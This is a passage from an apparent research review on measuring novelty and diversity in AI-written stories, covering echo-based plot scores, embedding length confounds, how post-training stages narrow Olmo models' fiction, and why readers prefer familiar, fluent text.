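1. Cut the story into segments of 30 to 50 words.
2. At each point *j* before segment *i*, have a model write 20 new continuations of the story so far.
3. Ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains something like segment *i*, ignoring details such as names. The share that do is the echo rate *pᵢⱼ*.
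4. Average the negative logarithms of the echo rates, giving more weight to echoes that appear when the model has seen less of the story:

score of segment i = −Σ 0.9^j × log pᵢⱼ / Σ 0.9^j

where both sums run over the points before segment *i*. For example, suppose the third segment turns up in 10% of continuations written after the first segment, and in 50% of those written after the second. Its score is (0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69) / 1.71, or about 1.54.

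The score agreed fairly well with human judgment. Across 159 segments, it had a correlation of 0.55 with how surprising four readers found them, higher than any one reader's correlation with the other three. Paraphrasing human-written stories lowered the score by only 4% on average, so it seems to measure plot rather than wording. GPT-4's judgments of whether two plot segments matched had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, compared with 0.50 for embeddings, although this test had only 20 pairs.

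With 20 continuations, however, the score can't distinguish a rare plot from a unique one. In a published example, segments that apparently had no echoes scored 13.82, while a segment echoed about once in 20 would score 3.00. Averages depend heavily on whether a single echo turns up. Xu and colleagues saw this with a GPT-4 story they had selected for its high score. It matched the human level with 20 continuations but scored 6.4 points below the human story with 100. Scoring a 500-word story takes 910 model calls, which cost about $7 in 2025.

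The score also measures surprise relative to what a model would write, which may differ from what an audience has read. A twist familiar to every reader of detective stories would score well if the model never produced it.

### How much diversity is enough

A score of 1.89 effective stories, or 3 distinct answers out of 10, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge, based partly on the finding that most pairs of responses to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses to different prompts, used as the baseline, typically had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

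Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and a register. They compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A typical pair had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

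Even this comparison uses only models' responses. In new data from 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so this figure alone doesn't show a lack of imagination. If 80% of people would do the same, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only 20% would, the models are much narrower than their audience. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure the human rate with a small group of crowdworkers, but they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

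Zhang and colleagues collected a human baseline by answering 100 of the prompts themselves. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly from the mountains, the eight researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist again, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight colleagues at one university are probably less varied than the public, so this baseline probably understates how much people's answers vary.

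The right baseline also depends on how people use the model. If a model answers a million strangers, its answers should be compared with those of many people. Twenty slogans generated for one copywriter are more fairly compared with twenty by one good copywriter. A baseline shows only what people do, so someone who thinks greeting cards are already too alike could reasonably want a model's cards to vary more than people's do.

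### When length looks like likeness

Embedding similarity partly depends on how long the texts are. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reexamined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022. They cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths and measured their similarity with the DeBERTa embedding model. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the original effect.

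They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, so that only the lengths were preserved. This reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter and then stopped getting shorter, which falsely appeared in the analysis as a change in what they said.

The problem is worst for embedding models that weren't trained to compare sentences, such as DeBERTa. Of the two models that were, mpnet was nearly unaffected, but BGE's score rose from 0.452 to 0.612. When Liu and Shu repeated Doshi and Hauser's measurement with all three models, they still found homogenization, so the confound doesn't discredit every study that uses embeddings. But it is a serious risk when a new model writes longer stories than the old one. Researchers can address it with little extra work by comparing texts of similar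 length, using more than one embedding model, and reporting how much of the result the random replacement reproduces.

### Same meaning, different form

Two texts can say similar things in different ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning but only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606.

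They then applied 25 measures to 18 recent models, putting each measure on a common scale:

similarity between models = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

*D_random* is the average distance between random pairs of responses, mostly to different prompts. *D_between* is the average distance between two models' responses to the same prompt, and *D_within* is the average distance between one model's responses to that prompt. The ratio (*D_random* − *D_between*) / (*D_random* − *D_within*) is 1 when two models are as alike as two attempts by the same model. For embeddings, it was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905. For BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, it was 0.341, so the models were saying similar things in different words.

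The choice of measure can determine whether models appear to be converging or diverging. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between responses from five families of open-weight models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when the same responses were measured with sentence matching.

Style can also vary less than meaning. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. The Vendi Scores for meaning were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models, but the scores for style were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models. A developer who measured only meaning would conclude that the models were nearly as varied as people and would miss the difference in style.

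### People and models as judges

Human ratings are the usual check on all these measures, but people don't fully separate the qualities either. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), evaluators scored sets of five stories separately for quality and diversity. One training method beat another on diversity by about 31% in the human ratings but by only 10.5% on the automatic measure. The researchers suggest that people were reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories were poor, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation.

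Models are cheaper judges than people, and on some tasks they do reasonably well. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a model rated the originality of unusual uses for everyday objects, and its agreement with people was about 84% as high as the agreement between two human raters. Stories are much harder to judge than new uses for an object, and GPT models' tendency to rate pseudo-literary nonsense highly suggests caution.

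*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared a model judge's assessments of novelty with measures based on embeddings and word sequences. The measures largely agreed on which prompts led to novel responses, but much less on which of ten responses to one prompt was the most novel. They are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to choosing the best of twenty drafts for a user.

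### A measurement plan

To test whether a new version of its model writes better stories, a developer could collect 20 stories per prompt from each version, with the same length limit, and 20 from people who are supervised to make sure they don't use a model. The prompts should cover several kinds of request, because a model that writes good slogans may not write good eulogies. The developer would then report separate scores for quality, novelty and diversity alongside the human results.

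| Score | How to obtain it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Readers from the intended audience judge one story at a time, without knowing who wrote it. Some judge again a week later. | Repetition. Each of 20 lighthouse stories could earn top marks. |
| Novelty | Readers say how familiar the story's events and style are, and whether its surprises make sense. Sui Generis scores add a check on the plot. | Whether anyone wanted the surprise, and whether everyone is getting the same one. |
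| Diversity | People sort a sample of the stories into groups they consider different. Vendi Scores for meaning and for style, among stories of similar length, cover the rest. | Whether any story is good or new. Twenty stock plots would do well. |

Quality scores can miss repetition across a model's outputs, which is easy to overlook because most testing involves choosing the better of two responses. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that a human or model judge who sees outputs one at a time can't detect that a model keeps producing the same thing.

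Scoring quality, novelty and diversity separately also shows which of them a change to the model has made worse. If novelty rises and quality falls, the new version may just be stranger. If quality and novelty both rise while diversity falls, the model may be repeating one very good story. How much of one to give up for another depends on the task, and combining the scores into a single number would fix that trade-off without stating it.

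Once a developer trains a model to raise one of these scores, the score becomes weaker evidence because the model may learn to exploit the score's flaws. Distinct-n would reward the guardian who kindled his lantern, and a Vendi Score based on embeddings would reward changing Elias's name. The developer should keep at least one measure out of training, preferably the one in which readers sort stories by hand.

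## Does preference tuning narrow creative output?

Post-training made stories more alike in each of the model families described below, at least before any adjustment for quality. Preference tuning causes some of this loss of diversity, but supervised fine-tuning sometimes causes more. How much each stage contributes seems to depend on the data the developer uses at that stage.

To see the effect of each training stage, researchers need copies of the model from before and after it. Most companies release only the finished model, so much of the evidence comes from the Olmo family, whose developers published the intermediate versions.

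Early evidence that preference tuning narrows output came from summaries rather than stories. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained versions of a small LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The version trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences wrote summaries that were much more similar, in both wording and embeddings, than those from the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts and the preference-tuned model wrote longer responses to those instructions.

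Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model made summaries worse and less varied, even though one would expect it to preserve variety. A developer who wants more varied stories therefore can't assume that increasing this penalty will help.

### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all built on the same base model. They collected 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code and stories. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines:

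- **Think** reasons step by step before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** skips supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

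The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, measured by embeddings and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning removed little variety from the Think line, but little was left by the time it began, so the small drop doesn't show that preference tuning is nearly harmless. The Instruct line had kept more variety, and preference tuning then reduced it by 23 points, leaving the two lines at almost the same level.

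The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Diversity had fallen by 62% by then, and it later partly recovered. Karouzos and colleagues plausibly credit the recovery to Instruct's broader data, but they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also have contributed.

Another reason not to rule out preference tuning as a cause too quickly is that the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had been through post-training themselves. If preference tuning made GPT-4 more likely to write tidy endings, a model trained on GPT-4's stories could learn to do the same during supervised fine-tuning. Some of the loss in the first column may therefore be an indirect effect of preference tuning, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

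Karouzos and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning also reduces variety, since a model that plans every story in the same way could end up with the same plot. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, variety generally didn't recover. Stories became slightly more varied, but the average distance between them rose by only 0.046, compared with a fall of 0.34 from the base model.

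### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Story writing showed the sharpest conflict between quality and diversity of any task in the study. By the Vendi Score, a set of 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories, while sets from the finished Think and Instruct models contained about 2.6. Yet the finished models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

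An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, made those comparisons. It may be somewhat biased toward the tuned models' polished style, so the 97% figure could overstate how often human readers would prefer their stories. But base models' stories often drift off topic or become incoherent, so people would very likely also prefer the tuned stories by a wide margin.

The Think model's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two of its stories might share few phrases but still have similar characters who learn similar lessons.

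RL-Zero kept roughly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, which makes sense because nothing in its training rewarded good stories. This result shows that reinforcement learning needn't make a model's fiction less varied, but not that a model can learn to write better fiction without losing variety.

### Flatter within each story

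A model could write stories that are very similar to each other but each full of surprises. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, also found less variation within individual stories. They took human-written stories, cut each off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a larger Olmo model write the rest. This let them compare each continuation with what the human author had written next.

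The stories came from three sources: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me A Story (a collection written by recruited writers in workshops, from prompts), and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

One measure concerned how evenly a story moves between topics. A human writer might spend six sentences in a kitchen and then jump to a funeral twenty years earlier. Li and colleagues measured the distance in meaning from each sentence to the next, and then how much those distances varied within a continuation. They also measured how much style varied from one story to another. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

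| Version | Unevenness of topic jumps, compared with people | Variation in style between stories (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −8.0% | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −15.1% | 0.84 |
| After preference tuning | −22.2% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | −22.2% | 0.52 |

As they moved through their topics, the tuned models made slightly larger jumps than humans on average, but their jumps varied less in size. Preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning each account for about a third of this gap in variation. The rest was already present in the base model, so undoing all post-training wouldn't bring the variation up to the human level.

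The emotional content also changed. Sentences with conflict as the main emotion fell from 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the final one, compared with about 20% for the human authors. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for people.

*New Yorker* fiction lost the most because the tuned model writes in nearly the same way whatever it is continuing, and these stories started farthest from that default. Sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity made up about 41% of the human *New Yorker* continuations but only about 20% of the final model's. The other two collections started at about 23% and 26% and dropped by 6 or 7 points. Their drops were smaller because the amateur stories were already closer to the model's default, not because the model is better at continuing them. The pattern holds for emotion and style but is less clear for topic jumps, where StoryStar's authors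 were slightly more uneven than *The New Yorker*'s.

Li and colleagues consider the objection that post-training may just be good editing, since a human editor might also cut the melodrama from a base model's draft and give it a consistent style. They make two replies.

They first reply that the final model ended up farther from human emotion than the base model, but in the muted direction. Their percentages don't really support this. For conflict, the base model was 27 points above the human level and the final model was about 12 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the gaps were 12 and 8 points, and for neutral sentences they were equal. So the final model was too muted, but by this count it was at least as close to people as the base model.

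The other reply is more convincing because *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, and the tuned models moved away from it more than from anything else.

Li and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from between 55% and 68% in the base versions to between 33% and 39% in the tuned ones. The share also fell in Olmo, but these three models ended up only a little below the human 41%, so "flattening" may describe Olmo better than the others, at least for emotion. Nobody asked readers what they thought of the continuations, so it remains unclear whether people notice the flatness or mind it.

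### Where Elias came from

Researchers can use the lighthouse stories to try to trace one narrow habit back to the training data. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories by giving simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", to four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI (which makes Olmo). At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

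If models simply repeated what they had read most often, these words should be common in the training text. They aren't:

| Source | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary published novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |

The name is much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but the models use it 46 times as often as it appears in those stories. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 (3.8%) contain any of the 11 words. Many of the rest are fan fiction, and some involve crude jokes or adult content.

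The share of stories with at least one of the words does rise in the later stages, from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. That is a reason to suspect the later stages, but the word counts don't fully explain the pattern, because a model that matched even the highest of these rates would use one of the words in only about one story in nine. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but didn't test, that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave a gentle old man in a lighthouse as one of the safest options.

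Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred response of each pair in the preference data. Comparing those counts with counts from the rejected responses might be more informative, because preference tuning trains the model on the difference between the two. If lighthouses appeared in 8% of the preferred stories and 2% of the rejected ones, training would push the model toward lighthouses even though most preferred stories had none. Olmo's data is public, so someone could make this comparison.

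*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examined 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that the favorite character names depend on the model and the language. When the researchers banned the known favorites, the models began to overuse other names. This suggests that removing the name Elias from the training data wouldn't help much, because models tend to settle on a few choices, whatever they are.

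### Closer to the average

The stories in that test came from bare requests, and more detailed prompts might draw out more variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. They compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with human stories that had at least 100 upvotes. They used only pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer would have read the other's story first.

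Each set contained a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, and the task was to choose which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference's. People judged 100 of these sets, and two annotators agreed on 86% of them. An automatic method that agreed with the annotators 82% of the time then judged tens of thousands more.

When a model's story was compared with one story by a person and one by a model, the person's was closer only 9% to 17% of the time. For most of the models, when one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference story, that candidate was closer 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was a person's story, the candidate by another person was closer only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than another person's.

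That last result is what one would expect if models write something like the average human story. If people's stories were points on a circle and the model's story were at the center, two stories chosen at random would be farther apart than either is from the model's story two times out of three. So a model can match each individual writer well and still offer almost none of the variety among them.

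Thennal D K and Hatzel also included three stages of the smaller Olmo model. The version with only supervised fine-tuning repeated itself the least of the ten models, and the versions after preference tuning and reinforcement learning repeated themselves more. They left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories, so their results don't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

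### Images

Something similar happens in image generators. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how image generators trained to score well on a reward model, a learned measure of human preference, converge on a few high-scoring looks, such as glossy surfaces or overexposure. In one example, a prompt asked for minimalism and the generator produced an oily, overworked picture, which a person scored low but the reward model scored high.

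To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues built a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and tones. This is a harsher test than repeatedly asking for "a picture". A model that fails it not only has a narrow default but has also lost some of its ability to vary its output on request. The researchers were promoting their own remedy, which gave them a reason to choose tests on which other methods do badly.

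### Was the lost variety mostly bad writing?

A base model's 16 stories might be varied partly because several of them are nonsense. If post-training only removes the nonsense, the drop from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6 is harmless.

Where answers are checkable, researchers can test this by discarding the wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity fell among all of a model's answers, and then how much it fell among the correct answers alone:

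share of the loss that is genuine narrowing = fall among correct answers / fall among all answers

For example, suppose that post-training lowers the diversity of all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and the diversity of correct answers from 0.22 to 0.10. The falls are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss is genuine narrowing and 40% comes from making fewer mistakes. The real results varied a great deal:

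| Task | Share that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths problems (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The objection is therefore mostly right about code but mostly wrong about instruction following. Even on HumanEval, the Think model's correct solutions were very similar by a measure of program structure.

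Stories allow no such split, because there is no answer key that says which ones to discard. The nearest attempt is by Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, who had an AI judge rate the quality of stories written from 100 prompts, and also rate how similar pairs of them were. With all ratings running from 0 to 1, each pair received the score

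quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Without the quality weighting, preference-tuned Llama models wrote less varied stories than the base models or the versions with only supervised fine-tuning. With it, they scored higher than both. This is probably the strongest evidence for the objection, but the formula can hide a large loss of variety. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7. A pair of stories from the base model scores 0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.072, and a pair from the tuned model scores 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.192. The tuned model scores more than twice as high, although its stories are much more alike.

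The score is useful to someone choosing between the two models, who would rather have two good stories than six bad ones, but it doesn't show whether the good stories are as varied as before. For code, Shypula and colleagues could look at valid programs alone, and among those, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive than that of models with only supervised fine-tuning.

Two of the comparisons by Thennal D K and Hatzel also count against the objection. Olmo's stories became more alike between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, when the model could already write coherently, so there was less nonsense left to remove. The Reddit stories were good enough to earn 100 upvotes yet varied far more than the models' did, which shows that good stories can differ more than a tuned model's usually do. This second comparison is imperfect because many people wrote the Reddit stories,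 and any one of them would probably repeat themselves across 16 attempts.

The loss of incoherent stories probably explains some of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6, but is unlikely to explain all of it, and the share is hard to put as a percentage. Researchers could get a better answer by asking readers to discard the bad stories from both the base and the tuned model before sorting the rest by hand.

### Models can also be too varied

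The other objection is that tuned models aren't always narrower than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match:

ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

If people choose equally among four answers, two people will give the same answer a quarter of the time. If a model chooses equally between two of those answers, two of its responses will match half of the time. That is twice the rate for people, so its ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and one below 1 means it is more varied. Computer programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were.

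They tested four small post-trained models. On opinion surveys, three of the four were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too narrow, but both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than the human ones used for comparison. Some of that extra variety may be bad output again, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

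Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models on the human answers with supervised fine-tuning. With enough examples, diversity moved toward the human level, whether it had started above or below it. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model's typical ratio within 10% of 1, although one model at first became much narrower, after only a few examples.

None of this involved stories or preference tuning, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that preference tuning narrows fiction. But it does make the base model's level of variety seem like a poor target. In the *New Yorker* test, the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so restoring all of that variety would overshoot the human level.

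Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so examples written by two models should produce a narrower range of stories than examples written by thousands of people. This fits the finding that supervised fine-tuning narrows some models much more than others. Preference tuning, by contrast, doesn't aim to reproduce the range of stories that people write.

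## Do people want the familiar, or do rating methods exaggerate it?

Preference tuning moves a model toward whatever raters pick, so the case for familiar stories depends partly on why raters pick them. Raters may simply enjoy a familiar story about a lighthouse keeper more than an unusual one told through notes about wet towels. But they may also prefer the familiar story only on a first, quick reading, or only by a small margin that training then turns into a consistent preference in the model.

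### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

The best-known evidence that people prefer AI writing comes from a poetry study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024). It compared poems by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, with poems ChatGPT 3.5 wrote "in the style of" each poet. Porter and Machery used the first poems the model produced instead of picking the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell the two kinds apart and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In another, 696 people rated ten poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as rhythm, beauty and originality.

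ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher than the human poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every ChatGPT poem outscored every human one. The largest gap was in rhythm. Originality was the only quality on which ChatGPT had no significant lead, so readers don't seem to have liked its poems for being new. Porter and Machery think readers preferred these poems because they were easier to understand. ChatGPT's poems express their themes and emotions directly, and people who rarely read poetry may mistake a difficult poem for an incoherent one.

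This is only indirect evidence about familiarity. About 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. In the full set of poems, 89% of ChatGPT's rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. People who seldom read poems may expect them to rhyme, so ChatGPT's poems may have been closer to what these readers expected. But rhyme and plain language also make a poem easier to follow, and the experiments can't separate the effect of meeting readers' expectations from the effect of being easy to understand.

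The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the poems' merit in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Even if he is right, the ratings could still be accurate, because a banal poem can please people who read it once.

Ratings also depend on who readers think the author is. When Porter and Machery told participants that a model had written all the poems, overall quality scores were about 0.8 points lower than when they credited human poets. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed the 230 participants who were told nothing about authorship. For each extra point these readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that a person had written it. In a separate online test with 50 pictures, 47% of the people most hostile to AI art still chose an AI picture as their favorite. People's general opinions of AI work are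 therefore a poor guide to which works they will like.

### Experts and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with the work of 28 writers trained in graduate creative-writing programs. The writers and three commercial models produced excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which was human. The writers were never shown their own work.

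When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 would mean no preference). General readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.82, and chose them in 50% to 62% of quality comparisons, depending on the model.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked judges to explain their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that an excerpt was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning.

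Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, and both experts and general readers then preferred the AI excerpts. Experts chose them in about 58% of quality comparisons and general readers in about 70%. The fine-tuned excerpts had largely lost the model's usual style, and an AI detector flagged only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. General readers' preference for AI writing may therefore not be simply a taste for smooth, typical prose that experts have lost.

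The AI's lead among general readers grew when its usual style was removed. If they had been voting for that style, the AI should have lost votes. The comparison is indirect because readers compared each kind of AI excerpt with human ones, not with each other, and only ChatGPT was fine-tuned. Prose in Han Kang's style is also new only to people who haven't read her. Still, the result suggests that general readers tolerate the typical style more than they seek it out.

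General readers also agreed very little with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08, while the experts' was 0.41. The general readers' mild preference for AI prose is therefore an average over people who wanted quite different things.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such disagreements are real differences in taste rather than noise. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and judgments from 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, shifts in emotion, and how predictable the text was to a language model. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then checked which features it relied on most.

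The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how the rhetoric varied and how emotions moved through the story. Some of this apparent difference may come from the texts, because experts and non-experts read different collections. In one dataset, for example, critics judged film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4, while in another business students judged synopses by average writers and a much smaller model.

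Ordinary readers don't seem to dislike novelty as such. *Death of the Novel(ty)* used a model to score passages on how novel their expressions were and how well those expressions made sense. Both experts and ordinary readers tended to prefer passages with higher novelty scores, but only ordinary readers tended to prefer those with higher scores for making sense. Most people may therefore welcome a fresh phrase as long as they can understand it.

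Readers can also like a text best while finding it the least original. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) had 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds rank four endings to Japanese stories. The story's author wrote one ending, and GPT-4 wrote the other three: one from the first half of the story alone, one from detailed instructions, and one that the author then edited. The edited endings ranked highest for quality and lowest for originality, although the differences were small compared with the variation within each kind of ending. Raters asked only "Which is better?" would have had no way to report that the endings they preferred seemed less original.

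### Familiar, easy or worn out

Psychologists have several explanations for why people like what they know. In 1968 Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more favorably the more often they had seen them, which he called the **mere-exposure effect**. Another explanation is **processing fluency**. When something is easy to take in, people tend to find it more pleasant, truer and better made.

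AI text often has this second advantage. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. The effect also appears outside creative work. *From complexity to clarity* found that people considered GPT's simpler summaries of scientific papers much clearer than the originals and viewed them somewhat more favorably overall.

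Processing fluency favors conventional writing from the first sentence. Mere exposure works through repeated encounters, so it can also help an odd poem once somebody has read it three or four times. A rating taken after one reading captures the benefit of fluency but misses any liking for the odd poem that might develop with rereading.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed around 1970 that as a work becomes more novel or complex, people like it more up to a point and then less, in an **inverted U**. Too little novelty bores them, too much confuses them, and the best amount depends on what they already know. A difficult poem could be past the peak for someone who reads one poem a year, but close to it for a graduate of a writing program who finds the ChatGPT version dull.

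This would explain much of the disagreement between experts and general readers. But unless someone measures novelty separately and predicts beforehand where the peak will be, the curve can fit almost any result.

Repetition should also move a work along the curve, because a second reading makes the washing-machine story less confusing and a tenth encounter with Elias makes him duller. There is little direct evidence on this. *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems* had 128 people read each poem twice, because earlier research suggested that rereading deepens appreciation. But they rated the poems only after the second reading, so the study can't show how much their opinions changed. Neither Porter and Machery nor Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to return to a text or to read one model's writing for a month.

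### How a small bias narrows a model

Typicality bias is raters' tendency to score familiar text higher when its quality is otherwise equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different group from the one behind *NoveltyBench*, show how it could make a model repetitive. They treat text as typical if a base model gives it a high probability, and assume that raters reward this as well as quality:

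reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Here α is how strongly typicality affects the score, and zero would mean no bias. (Zhang and colleagues include another term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out.)

As described earlier, preference tuning tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. The probabilities that do this best have a known form:

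tuned probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the rewards by a large β makes them nearly irrelevant, so the model stays close to where it started, while a small β turns minor differences in reward into large differences in probability.

Now take the base model as the starting point and put the biased reward into this formula. The typicality term becomes e^(α × log(base probability)/β), which is the same as the base probability raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the base probability already in the formula gives

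tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Typicality therefore counts twice, because the model was already more likely to write typical text and the raters then reward it for doing so. Among equally good responses, the quality term cancels out, leaving only the base probability raised to the power γ.

Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good openings:

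| Opening | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
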